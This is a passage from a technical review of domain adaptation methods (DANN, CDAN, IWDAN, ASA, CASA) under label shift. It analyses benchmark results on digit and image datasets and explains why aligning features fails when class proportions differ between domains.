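| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 50% | 30.3% | 37.1% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 100% | 49.4% | 81.9% |

When the target contained all ten digits, DANN beat the source-only model by 12 points in one direction between MNIST and USPS and by 33 in the other. It did worse than the source-only model, by 12 to 31 points, in three of the four cases where the target was missing half of the digits. The exception was USPS to MNIST on digits 5 to 9, where DANN did better by 7 points.

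Wu and colleagues summarise these results by writing that DANN does much worse than source-only training under label shift, but the fourth case does not fit that summary. The numbers in that row are consistent with the rest of the table. The source-only model never sees target data, so its accuracy on all ten digits should be close to the average of its accuracies on the two halves, which is 49.9%. The table lists 49.4%.

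The exception is consistent with the 50% ceiling. Alignment must hurt a source-only model that already scores above 50%, as in the first three cases. On digits 5 to 9 of MNIST, the source-only model scored 30.3%, so alignment could still improve it. DANN reached 37.1%, which is below the ceiling and far below the 81.9% it reached when the target had all ten digits.

DANN's scores also vary widely around the ceiling. The 28.2% on USPS digits 5 to 9 is 22 points below it, so class proportions cannot explain all the errors. The encoder probably matched many images with the wrong digit, which can happen even when class proportions are equal. The 57.6% on MNIST digits 0 to 4 is above the ceiling, which is possible only if alignment was incomplete or the classifier made errors on the source. By the bound for approximate alignment, the source error and the total variation distance between the source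 and target features must have totaled at least 8 percentage points.

### Milder shifts on standard benchmarks

Tachet des Combes and colleagues made a milder change than removing half the classes. They kept only 30% of the source examples from the first half of the classes and left the target unchanged. If the classes start out equal, this gives a gap of about 27 points in total variation and an accuracy ceiling of about 73%. They ran DANN five times on each of 21 transfer tasks from four datasets, using the default settings of its published code. They used a network similar to LeNet for the digits and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for the rest.

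| Dataset | Original: no adaptation | Original: DANN | Gain | Altered: no adaptation | Altered: DANN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST and USPS) | 77.2% | 93.2% | 16.0 | 75.7% | 83.2% | 7.6 |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 13.5 | 49.0% | 52.9% | 3.8 |
| Office-31 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 4.9 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 0.5 |
| Office-Home | 56.4% | 59.6% | 3.2 | 51.3% | 51.8% | 0.5 |

DANN's gain fell by half or more on every dataset. Having less training data explains little of this on the first three, where the unadapted model lost at most 2 points while DANN lost 7 to 10. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes and few images of each, the unadapted model lost 5 points and DANN lost 8, so part of the decline there comes from having less data.

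Some individual tasks also showed negative transfer, which the averages don't show. On the altered Office-31, DANN was worse than no adaptation in five of the six tasks, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Its average gain was positive only because it gained 7 points on the task from Amazon pictures to webcam shots. On the altered Office-Home, DANN was worse than no adaptation in five of twelve tasks, compared with two on the original data. Most of these losses are under a point and would be hard to distinguish from noise on their own.

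The same alteration has different effects on the two digit tasks. USPS has a larger share of zeros and ones than MNIST, so discarding those digits from an MNIST source widens an existing gap. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class proportions of altered MNIST and USPS is more than twice that between altered USPS and MNIST. DANN gained 3 points over no adaptation on the first task and 12 on the second.

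CDAN held up better. Its gain over no adaptation fell from 18.6 to 12.6 points on the digits, from 17.2 to 11.2 on VisDA and from 9.4 to 5.9 on Office-31. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that CDAN weakly encourages features to match within each class. The lower bound still applies to CDAN, but these networks were far from perfect alignment. For example, DANN scored 96.0% on the altered webcam-to-SLR task, about 22 points above the ceiling for that alteration.

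They also tested different amounts of label shift on the transfer from MNIST to USPS. For each of 100 tasks, they kept a random fraction of each digit, between 10% and 100%, in either the source or the target. They rejected some draws by hand so that the divergences between source and target class proportions were evenly spread. The accuracy of both DANN and CDAN fell sharply as the proportions became more different. Because the fractions were random, this result does not depend on which half of the classes they chose to make rare.

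### Opposite classes made rare in each domain

In *Mining Label Distribution Drift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Li, Ding and Liu (2020) produced larger shifts by discarding 75% of the source examples in the first half of the classes and 75% of the target examples in the second half. If the classes start out equal, the first half then makes up 20% of the source and 80% of the target. The 60-point gap and 40% ceiling are the same as in the label shift row of the invented X-ray example.

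The datasets were Office-31, VisDA and ImageCLEF-DA, which has 600 images from each of three domains (Caltech-256, ImageNet and Pascal VOC). All the methods used ResNet-50, and the results are averages over five random removals.

| Altered dataset | Source-only | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (six tasks) | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.1% |
| ImageCLEF-DA (six tasks) | 75.7% | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| VisDA (one task) | 41.0% | 33.9% | 38.5% |

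DANN and CDAN both scored below the source-only model on all thirteen tasks. The largest losses on Office-31, of 25 and 23 points, came from transfers between webcam and SLR photographs, which look very similar. The source-only model is most accurate on these tasks, so a ceiling on accuracy can cause the largest drop there. On Office-31 and ImageCLEF-DA, DANN still finished 9 or 10 points above the ceiling, which again suggests incomplete alignment.

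Both studies use VisDA, and together they show that DANN does worse as the shift in class proportions grows. On the original data, DANN improved on the unadapted model by 13.5 points in Tachet des Combes et al. and by 19.1 in Li et al. The improvement fell to 3.8 points with the milder alteration, and DANN did 7.1 points worse than the unadapted model with the stronger one. The two teams used different code, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the downward trend is clear.

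Li and colleagues also discarded intermediate amounts of data on the transfer from Amazon pictures to webcam shots. If all classes start out equally common, discarding a fraction r of the examples from opposite halves of the classes in the two domains creates a gap of r/(2 − r). The ceiling is one minus this gap, or 86% when r is 25%, 67% when r is 50%, 55% when r is 62.5% and 40% when r is 75%. Every method they tested lost accuracy as the gap grew. At the largest gap, the source-only model scored 66.1% and DANN scored 50.7%.

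Discarding data could lower accuracy even if the domains still matched, because it leaves fewer images to learn from and makes some classes rare. Li and colleagues separated these effects from the effect of mismatch with a control on the same task. They discarded 50% or 75% of the examples either from the same fifteen classes in both domains or from opposite classes. DANN did about as well as on the full data when the same classes were rare in both domains, but its accuracy dropped steeply when opposite classes were rare. Both versions leave similar amounts of data and similarly uneven classes, so the loss must come from the mismatch between the domains.

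The mismatch can also lower accuracy without any alignment. A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends not to predict that class, and in this design the classes that are rare in the source are common in the target. Both DANN and the source-only model scored close to zero on two such classes. Comparing DANN with the source-only model is therefore the right test of alignment, because the source-only model's score already includes this loss.

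### Accuracy during training

If alignment causes the errors, they should grow as the source and target features become more similar. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* tests this by tracking DANN's target accuracy during training on four transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, with every image reduced to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source training accuracy kept improving. Straight lines fitted to the four target accuracy curves all slope downwards.

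The paper attributes the decline to the differing class proportions, but these four runs have no control with equal proportions. MNIST and USPS have similar proportions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence that Tachet des Combes and colleagues report for them implies that they differ by at most 12 points in total variation, so the ceiling is at least 88%. Accuracy could also fall as training continues because images are matched with the wrong digit, which can happen at any class proportions.

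Two more experiments in the paper widen the gap in class proportions between MNIST and USPS. One discards 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, as in the altered digit task above. The other uses only zeros and ones and discards 70% of the zeros from MNIST. In both, the decline became more pronounced and was much larger than the variation between five runs. These results make the paper's explanation more plausible, although the evidence consists of curves for individual tasks.

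Tachet des Combes and colleagues also saw DANN's accuracy begin to fall after a few epochs (passes through the data) on digit datasets whose class proportions they had altered. When they reweighted the source classes to match the target, the same network improved steadily. This links the decline to the class proportions more directly than the earlier curves do.

A table of predictions for individual digits shows where the errors occur when the model transfers from an altered USPS, in which the digits 0 to 4 are rare, to the full MNIST. A digit with an importance weight above 1 is more common in the target than in the source.

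| Digit | Importance weight | Correct without adaptation | Correct with DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 2.24 | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 2.16 | 97.2% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 69.1% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 73.5% | 94.1% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 64.4% | 95.2% |
| 9 | 0.66 | 17.6% | 92.4% |

DANN improved results on every digit that is less common in the target than in the source, and worsened them on every digit that is more common, except 0, whose weight is close to 1. Errors like these follow from the counting argument, because an aligned classifier cannot assign enough images to the digits that have become more common.

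The model mostly mislabels digits as similar-looking digits that are common in the source. The share of fours it called nines rose from 0.4% without adaptation to 18.4% with DANN, and the share of ones it called eights rose from 2.3% to 16.4%. The share of threes it called fives rose from 19.9% to 26.3%, so most of that confusion existed before adaptation.

Overall accuracy still rose from 74.5% to 86.7%, mainly because DANN corrected errors on the nines. A user who looked only at this figure would conclude that adaptation had worked, although the model had become worse at four of the five digits that the shift made more common.

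Factors other than class proportions also affect this total, and alignment was again incomplete. The weights in the table imply a gap of about 21 points and a ceiling of about 79%. DANN exceeded that ceiling by 8 points.

The confusion-matrix estimator's weights show the same process, since perfect alignment pushes them all to 1. In the run shown in the table, the estimate for the digit 3 was 1.33 under DANN, against a true weight of 2.24. During training, DANN's estimates first moved towards the true weights and then towards 1, as expected if the model first learns to recognise the target digits and alignment then erases the difference in proportions.

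The curves also affect how to read the same paper's benchmark table. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best target accuracy each method reached at the end of any epoch, to be fair to methods whose accuracy later falls. Nobody can pick the best epoch without target labels. A user who trained DANN for a fixed time on the altered data would probably get lower accuracy than the table shows, so the gains of 0.5 points on Office-31 and Office-Home could well be losses in practice.

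### Limits of simulated shifts

Randomly removing examples from a class changes its proportion but not the distribution of inputs within it. This helps isolate the effect of class proportions but imitates real data less well, since a hospital with more cases of a disease may also have sicker patients and different scanners. The altered benchmarks already contain a conditional shift, because renderings differ from photographs, but its size stays the same while the proportions change. These experiments therefore cannot show how a change in proportions interacts with a growing conditional shift.

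The experimenters also choose the size of the shift. The original benchmarks have fairly balanced classes, and the alterations create gaps of roughly 20 to 60 points. Real gaps can fall in that range, as with the pneumonia rates of the hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared, but the experiments don't measure how common such gaps are. The choice of classes also affects accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' digit tests, DANN scored 50.0% on USPS with one half of the digits and 28.2% with the other, under the same ceiling.

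The researchers did little to examine the strength of alignment, λ. Wu and colleagues fixed it at 1, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept the default settings. A smaller λ might have avoided some of the losses but reduced the gains when the proportions are equal. Three of the four studies also introduced a corrected method and used DANN as the baseline, so the researchers had little reason to search for settings that would help DANN.

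Most of this evidence concerns DANN and CDAN. The only evidence on plain Wasserstein alignment is the unstable result on points in the plane. Li and colleagues tested RAAN, which minimises the Wasserstein-1 distance while reweighting the source classes. RAAN scored below the source-only model on the altered Office-31 and ImageCLEF-DA and above it on VisDA, but because it reweights the classes, these scores are weak evidence of how WDGRL would behave.

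None of the four studies ran ADDA, which the proofs suggest may be harmed most. But ADDA starts from a copy of the source-only model, so stopping training early might preserve much of that model's accuracy. ADDA could be tested directly on the altered datasets that already exist.

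## Corrected methods as tests of the explanation

If unequal class proportions cause DANN to lose accuracy, a method that removes their effect should recover it. Some corrected methods reweight or resample the training examples until the class proportions match. Others replace alignment with a looser requirement that can be met even when the proportions differ.

### Generalized label shift

The main reweighting methods rely on an assumption that Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalized label shift. An encoder satisfies it if the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains:

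p_S(z|y) = p_T(z|y) for every class y

This is label shift in feature space. Renderings and photographs of a bus look different, so label shift does not hold for the inputs, but an encoder could still map both to the same features. The assumption also allows a perfect classifier whatever the class proportions are, which exact alignment does not.

Generalized label shift comes with a guarantee that needs only source labels. Let b be the classifier's error rate on the source class that it gets wrong most often. (The paper calls b the balanced error rate, a name that usually means the average over classes.) Then

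ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2b

The bound holds because each class has the same error rate in both domains, so the source and target errors are weighted averages of the same numbers, and neither can exceed the largest of them. In the label shift row of the X-ray example, the source rule misses 40% of ill patients and misclassifies 10% of healthy ones, so b is 40%. The joint error is therefore at most 80%, and its actual value is 50%.

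An encoder that gives every input the same feature vector also satisfies the assumption. A classifier on these features predicts the same class for every input, so b is 100% and the guarantee is vacuous. Training therefore has to keep b low as well.

A second bound covers features that match only roughly within each class:

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ b · Σ_c |p_S(c) − p_T(c)| + 2(k − 1)Δ

Here k is the number of classes, and Δ is the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. Training cannot change the class proportions, so it can tighten this bound only by lowering b and Δ.

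Under generalized label shift, giving each source example the importance weight of its class makes the source features have the same distribution as the target features. The corrected methods therefore align the target with the weighted source. If the source is 50% class A and 50% class B, and the target is 10% A and 90% B, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The weighted source is then also 10% A and 90% B, so a difference in class proportions no longer forces any errors.

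Weighted alignment can still match the wrong examples. If 10% of the target is truly A and a classifier with no source errors labels 10% of it A, its target error can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on which examples the encoder matched. Without weights, the range is 40% to 60%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment produces generalized label shift if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. But under that condition a perfect classifier already exists, so the condition assumes much of what training is supposed to achieve.

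### Estimating the weights without target labels

Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights during training by applying the estimator of Lipton and colleagues to the network's own predictions. Let C(i,j) be the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive the prediction i, and let μ(i) be the share of target examples that receive the prediction i. Under generalized label shift, the classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often in both domains, so

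μ = Cw, and therefore w = C⁻¹μ

Take the 50/50 source and 10/90 target again, with a classifier that is right on 90% of each class in both domains. It labels 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of the target A and the other 82% B. The equations are

0.45 w_A + 0.05 w_B = 0.18
0.05 w_A + 0.45 w_B = 0.82

and their solution is w_A = 0.2 and w_B = 1.8, the true weights. Dividing the predicted shares by the source shares would have given 0.36 and 1.64, because half of the target examples that the classifier labels A really belong to B. Tachet des Combes and colleagues object to an earlier weighted method for this reason, since it takes its weights from predicted labels.

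The solution becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. An error of one percentage point in the predicted shares moves each weight by 0.025 at 90% accuracy and by 0.2 at 55% accuracy. The method therefore searches for the non-negative weights that bring Cw closest to μ, while keeping the sum of the weighted source shares at 1, instead of inverting C.

### Importance-weighted DANN

The corrected version of DANN is IWDAN, the importance-weighted domain adversarial network. Training repeats these steps:

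1. Start with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train for one epoch, and add up the source confusion matrix and the target predictions along the way.
3. At the end of the epoch, solve for new weights and average them equally with the old ones.
4. Use the result in the next epoch's losses.

In the 10/90 example, exact estimates would move the weight for class A from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, 0.3, and so on towards 0.2. On the small Office datasets, the method updates the weights only every 15 epochs so that each estimate uses more predictions. The extra computation is negligible.

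The domain loss multiplies each source example's term by the weight of its class. The encoder then approximately minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the target features and the weighted source features. When the encoder correctly separates A and B in both domains, the best domain classifier has a loss of 1.71 bits without weights, and DANN trains the encoder to raise it. With the true weights, the loss is at its maximum of 2 bits, so it doesn't push the encoder to change the features.

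The label loss gets different weights, 1/(k p_S(y)), which give every source class the same total influence. Applying both changes to CDAN produces IWCDAN.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran each method with the true weights, which they calculated from the target labels. The table compares these versions with DANN on the original and altered benchmarks from the previous section.

| Dataset | DANN, original data | DANN, altered | IWDAN, altered | True weights, altered |
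|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.2% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 61.9% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31 | 82.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 59.6% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

With true weights, accuracy on the altered data is higher than DANN's accuracy on the original data in all four rows. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the correction, because the class proportions are also slightly mismatched in the original data and true weights help there too. When true weights are used on both versions of the data, the alteration lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on the digits, 2.1 on VisDA and 0.9 on Office-31. It lowers DANN's accuracy by 9.9, 9.0 and 6.6 points. The network, the data and the default settings are the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch in class proportions caused most of DANN's loss.

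The versions with true weights show whether errors come from a wrong explanation or from poorly estimated weights. If they had also failed, the explanation would be in doubt. They succeeded, so IWDAN's remaining shortfall of 1.8 to 3.3 points comes from estimating the weights. Users of unsupervised adaptation could not run these versions because they don't know the true weights.

The paper's ablation on the altered digits applies the two sets of weights separately, using true weights in the domain loss.

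| Where the weights apply | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Label loss only | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Domain loss only | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Both | 94.5% | 94.8% |

This distinguishes the effect of alignment from a simpler explanation, that the label classifier saw too few examples of the rare digits and learned to neglect them. Weighting the label loss addresses that problem, but it improved DANN by only 1.3 points, compared with 11.2 for weighting the domain loss. With estimated weights, weighting the domain loss alone still brought DANN to 92.5%. CDAN benefits more from weighting the label loss, perhaps because its domain classifier also receives the label classifier's predictions.

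IWDAN also beat DANN on all 100 of the digit tasks with randomly altered class proportions, by 6.6 points on average and by more where the proportions differed more. IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94 of these tasks, by 2.3 points on average. All the benchmark scores are the best over all epochs, which favours DANN, so the advantage after a fixed number of epochs is probably larger.

Errors in the estimated weights can reduce accuracy on individual digits. In the transfer from altered USPS to MNIST, IWDAN classified 97.7% of ones correctly, against 70.8% for DANN, and 96.9% of fours, against 78.2%. But it classified only 82.1% of sevens correctly, against 94.1% for DANN, and misclassified 11% of them as nines. Its estimated weight was 0.55 for seven (true weight 0.70) and 0.78 for nine (true weight 0.66). The weighted source therefore contained too few sevens and too many nines, and the encoder matched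 that mixture. With the true weights, IWDAN's accuracy on sevens was 92.7%.

### Estimating proportions with a damaged classifier

The estimate is correct if the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains. Training is supposed to make these rates equal, but it needs the weights to do so. Suppose the classifier from the worked case is still right on 90% of each source class but on only 80% of each target class. It then labels 26% of the target as A, and the equations give weights of 0.4 for A and 1.6 for the other class. Those weights would be correct if A made up 20% of the target, but it makes up only 10%.

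Aligning to these weights can make any errors in them permanent. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the target features exactly match the weighted source features, the estimator returns the weights already in use, whether or not they are correct. In the example, a classifier aligned to the 20/80 source labels 20% of the target as A, so the estimate stays wrong and the target error is at least 10%. Even these rough weights are much better than unweighted alignment, which forces an error of 40%.

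The source-only model is not a reliable starting point for estimating the weights either. In the transfer from altered USPS to MNIST, it misclassified 38% of nines as fours, and the estimator gave fours a weight of 4.21 instead of 2.16. Over all ten digits, the estimated weights were a Euclidean distance of 2.31 from the true weights, slightly further than if every weight had been set to 1 (2.16). The weights under IWDAN ended at a distance of 0.38.

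It is only partly clear why IWDAN escapes from the poor start. The paper proves that, with no source errors, an update cannot move a class's weight further from the truth if the predicted share of that class lies between its true share and its share under the current weights. Suppose the current weights treat A as 50% of the target, the true share is 10% and the classifier predicts 26%. The new estimate is then 26%, which is closer to the truth. The weights keep improving as long as the predicted shares stay between the true shares and the shares under the current weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed this for most classes, but not for all of them early in training, when one class usually dominates the predictions. They state that they do not fully understand the dynamics.

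Learning the proportions from another source is one way to avoid this circularity, and the paper mentions the possibility of training with a few target labels. A hospital might know from its own records how common a disease is, even if nobody has labelled its X-rays. The method could then use weights close to the true ones from the first epoch.

Class-balanced sampling uses the classifier's predictions only to choose the examples in each batch. In *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment*, Jiang, Lao and colleagues (2020) choose source examples by their labels and target examples by their predicted labels, so that each batch contains the same classes in both domains. The predicted labels do not enter the loss, so a wrong one changes the make-up of a batch without directly teaching the network a wrong answer. The method needs no estimate of the class proportions, but it still depends on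 the classifier. With the 90% accurate classifier and the 10/90 target, a target sample meant to be half A would be only 26% A, because half of the examples predicted to be A belong to B. The gap in class proportions would shrink from 40 points to 24.

### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues, who describe the dependence of earlier reweighting methods on a good classifier as cyclic, avoid estimating proportions. They require only the density limit from their theorem, which now has to hold at every feature vector z:

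p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

The condition allows source features to lie where there are no target features, but not the reverse.

The smallest useful β depends on the shift. In the 10/90 case, a classifier that is right in both domains needs a region of feature space for class B that holds 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The target is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as concentrated there, so β must be at least 0.8. In general, 1 + β must be at least the largest importance weight, so β must be at least 1 when the target lacks half of ten equally common digits, and at least 3 when a class grows from 20% to 80%. With a smaller β, some error is unavoidable. At β = 0.5, the classifier can assign at most 75% of the target to class B, so its accuracy is at most 85%.

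The paper turns the condition into training losses in three ways, one of which caps the domain classifier's output. If r is the ratio of target to source density at a feature vector, the best probability of "source" is 1/(1 + r). The modified classifier cannot output more than 1/(2 + β), so wherever r is at most 1 + β, it outputs the cap and the encoder receives no gradient. With β = 0.8 the cap is 0.357. In the correct 10/90 arrangement, an ordinary domain classifier would output 0.833 for A and 0.357 for B, while the capped one outputs 0.357 for both.

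Another version relaxes the Wasserstein distance by letting each source location receive up to 1 + β times its own mass. When A and B sit at two points a distance d apart, the ordinary distance for the 10/90 target is 0.4d. The relaxed distance is 0.15d at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0.8. The critic for this version must output non-negative scores.

The remaining approach sorts the source examples in each batch by how closely they resemble target examples, as scored by the domain classifier or critic, and includes only the top 1/(1 + β) of them in the domain loss. At β = 4, this is a fifth of the source batch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not justify sorting within small batches, but they found that it worked well.

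The table below gives the relaxed losses' scores on the points in the plane with the 10/90 target, where the source-only model scored 89.4% and DANN 59.1%. It includes the spread across runs when it exceeds half a point.

| Loss | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped domain classifier | 66.0% ± 41.6 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Sorting, with domain classifier | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Relaxed Wasserstein, smooth critic output | 45.7% ± 41.5 | 66.4% ± 41.1 | 99.9% |
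| Relaxed Wasserstein, critic output cut off at zero | 97.6% ± 1.2 | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Sorting, with critic | 79.0% ± 5.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At β = 4 every version recovered almost perfect accuracy, as expected if forced matching caused the failure. The results at β = 0.5 fit the theory less well. Two versions scored far above the 85% ceiling, so their features cannot have satisfied the relaxed condition unless the classifier made errors on the source data. Training may have stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

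The unstable runs have another cause. At β = 2, the Wasserstein version with a smooth critic output reached only about 20% accuracy in two of its five runs, although β was large enough. Wu and colleagues found larger encoder weights in those runs, which suggests that the encoder stretched distances more than their theory allows. The loss also doesn't penalize an encoder that places every target example on the wrong class, because half of a balanced source can cover the entire target once β is 1 or more.

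The digit results show the same limit. The target again contains all ten digits or only half of them, and β is 4.

| Direction | Digits in target | Source-only | DANN | Capped classifier | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 64.4% | 60.8% |
| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 77.6% | 83.5% |
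| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 34.7% | 41.1% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 58.5% | 75.6% |

Both relaxed losses beat the source-only model in all four rows with missing digits, so the negative transfer is gone. Accuracy did not always recover, however. For USPS to MNIST with the digits 5 to 9, the best result at any β was 45.4%. The condition allows target images of these digits to land among the source's zeros to fours, and many probably did. Relaxation can also reduce accuracy when there is no shift. The paper describes its methods as comparable to DANN in that case, which is fair for sorting, but the capped classifier lost 23 points from USPS to MNIST.

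The user has to choose β without knowing the target proportions. The paper reports no clear relation between β and accuracy once β was large enough, and recommends setting β to 2 or 4, or estimating it from prior knowledge. Choosing β this way replaces the circular estimate with a guess about the largest likely shift.

### Support alignment

If β grows without limit in both directions, the only remaining requirement is about where features occur. The support of a distribution is the set of places where it has any probability. In *Adversarial Support Alignment*, Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022) propose making the supports of the source and target features equal, regardless of how much probability each place has. They measure the difference as the average distance from a source feature to the nearest point of the target support, plus the average distance from a target feature to the nearest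 point of the source support. If both domains have features only at A and B, the measure is zero even when the proportions are 50/50 in one domain and 10/90 in the other.

Calculating distances to a support is hard with hundreds of features, so the method, ASA, compares the scores of a domain classifier instead. In the 10/90 arrangement, the best classifier gives A a 0.833 probability of being from the source and B a 0.357 probability, and both scores occur in both domains. If the target also had a cluster that the source lacked, its score would be 0, which no source example has. The encoder would receive a gradient that pulls the cluster's score towards the nearest source score. Tong and colleagues prove that, when densities are bounded, the supports of the scores match if and only if the supports of the features do. The proof needs a domain classifier like DANN's, and they show that it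 fails for a Wasserstein critic like WDGRL's.

If a class makes up 1% of the target, a batch of 64 misses it entirely more than half the time. Matching the supports of two such batches would push the encoder towards ordinary alignment, so ASA stores the last 1,000 scores from each domain and includes them when it looks for nearest neighbours.

Tong and colleagues compared the corrected methods under increasing class imbalance. The source had equal classes, and the target proportions followed a power law with the classes ranked in random order. At the most severe setting with ten digits, the most common digit made up about 65% of the target and the rarest 0.6%, a total variation distance of 0.61 from the source. The table gives the average accuracy over classes, followed by the accuracy on the worst class after the slash, each as a median of five runs.

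| Method | USPS to MNIST, balanced | USPS to MNIST, severe | VisDA, balanced | VisDA, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 71.9% / 20.3% | 71.3% / 16.6% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 45.3% / 19.5% |
| DANN | 97.8% / 96.0% | 57.8% / 0.9% | 75.4% / 36.7% | 43.1% / 3.6% |
| IWDAN | 97.5% / 95.7% | 74.4% / 7.3% | 73.2% / 31.7% | 45.1% / 4.6% |
| Sorting, β = 4 | 87.4% / 5.6% | 81.5% / 39.3% | 72.4% / 37.8% | 50.7% / 18.6% |
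| ASA | 94.1% / 88.9% | 90.4% / 68.4% | 64.8% / 40.6% | 52.5% / 19.7% |

With exact alignment and no source errors, the classifier would assign only 10% of the target images to the digit that makes up 65% of them, so it could classify at most about 15% of that digit's images correctly. DANN's accuracy on its worst digit was even lower, at 0.9%. ASA came much closer to recovering the lost accuracy on digits, with 90.4% on average and 68.4% on the worst digit.

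IWDAN's result depends on the size of the shift. At the mildest imbalance, where the gap is about 33 points, IWDAN scored 95.7% on the digits and DANN scored 83.5%. At the severe setting, IWDAN fell to 74.4%, and its worst-digit accuracy was below the source-only model's. Poorly estimated weights would explain this, but the comparison did not include a version with true weights, which could have confirmed it.

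On VisDA, no method came close to the 75.4% that DANN reached with balanced classes. ASA beat the source-only model by 7 points at the severe setting but trailed DANN by 11 points when the classes were balanced. Ignoring class proportions protects against shifts in them but discards useful information when they match. The target sets at the severe setting also contain very few images of most classes, which may account for some of the remaining drop in accuracy.

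Matching supports can still align each target class with the wrong source class, making every target prediction wrong even though the supports are equal. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to ASA in *Conditional Support Alignment for Domain Adaptation with Label Shift*. Their method, CASA, tries to align the support of each class separately. It uses the classifier's predictions in place of the missing target labels and, like CDAN, gives the domain classifier the outer product of features and predictions. It does not need an estimate of the class proportions.

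The outer product adds no information to the features, as in CDAN, so any advantage must come from how training proceeds or from the other terms in the loss. CASA adds penalties for uncertain target predictions and for predictions that change when the input changes slightly, much like those Shu and colleagues added to DANN.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CASA on targets with randomly drawn class proportions, at several levels of imbalance. On USPS to MNIST at the most imbalanced setting, the average accuracy over classes was 73.8% for the source-only model, 71.0% for DANN, 73.3% for IWDAN, 84.7% for ASA and 88.3% for CASA. The method of Shu and colleagues scored 76.8%, so penalties like the ones it uses can explain part of CASA's lead over DANN but probably not all of it. From balanced classes to the most imbalanced setting, accuracy fell by 10 points for CASA and 27 for DANN.

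## Experiments in which the target moves further from the source

The altered datasets described so far change the class proportions and leave the images alone. The reverse experiment keeps the proportions fixed and changes the images, for example by rotating them. The counting argument cannot explain a failure there, so the failure must have another cause, such as a wrong match between classes. Hospital records, news and malware can drift both ways at once, which makes results on them harder to interpret.

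### Rotated digits

*Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (Wang, He and Katabi, 2020) trained networks on MNIST digits rotated by 0° to 45° and adapted them to digits rotated by 45° to 360°. Every 45° band contains the same 60,000 images, each turned by a random angle within the band, so the class proportions are identical in all bands. The table includes the paper's own methods, CIDA and PCIDA, and CUA, an earlier method that adapts to one band at a time, starting with the nearest.

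| Rotation | Source-only | DANN | ADDA | CUA | CIDA | PCIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° (source) | 98.4% | 98.1% | 95.0% | 91.4% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| 45–90° | 81.4% | 80.1% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 87.2% | 90.1% |
| 90–135° | 29.8% | 44.8% | 25.5% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 82.2% |
| 135–180° | 33.6% | 42.2% | 44.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| 180–225° | 41.4% | 43.6% | 59.2% | 52.7% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
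| 225–270° | 39.0% | 46.8% | 46.2% | 45.1% | 91.5% | 87.1% |
| 270–315° | 30.4% | 57.3% | 23.7% | 55.2% | 96.2% | 80.0% |
| 315–360° | 81.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 88.4% | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| Average of targets | 48.1% | 56.3% | 47.2% | 61.5% | 85.7% | 87.1% |

Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the angle. The last band borders the source band, because 360° is a full turn, and the source-only model does as well there as in the first target band. It also does better on upside-down digits than on digits lying on their side, probably because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same either way up.

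ADDA scored below the source-only model in four of the seven target bands, by 20 points in the last, and slightly below it on average. DANN scored 8 points above the source-only model on average and lost less than 2 points in each of the bands next to the source. Wang and colleagues write that both methods hardly improve accuracy, which is true of ADDA but understates DANN's gain.

Class proportions cannot have caused any of these losses in accuracy. ADDA trains one target encoder for all the target angles together, without labels, so the adversarial loss can move images from the near bands out of the right cluster. Rotation also makes wrong matches easy, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and the adversarial loss does not penalize placing it among the source's nines.

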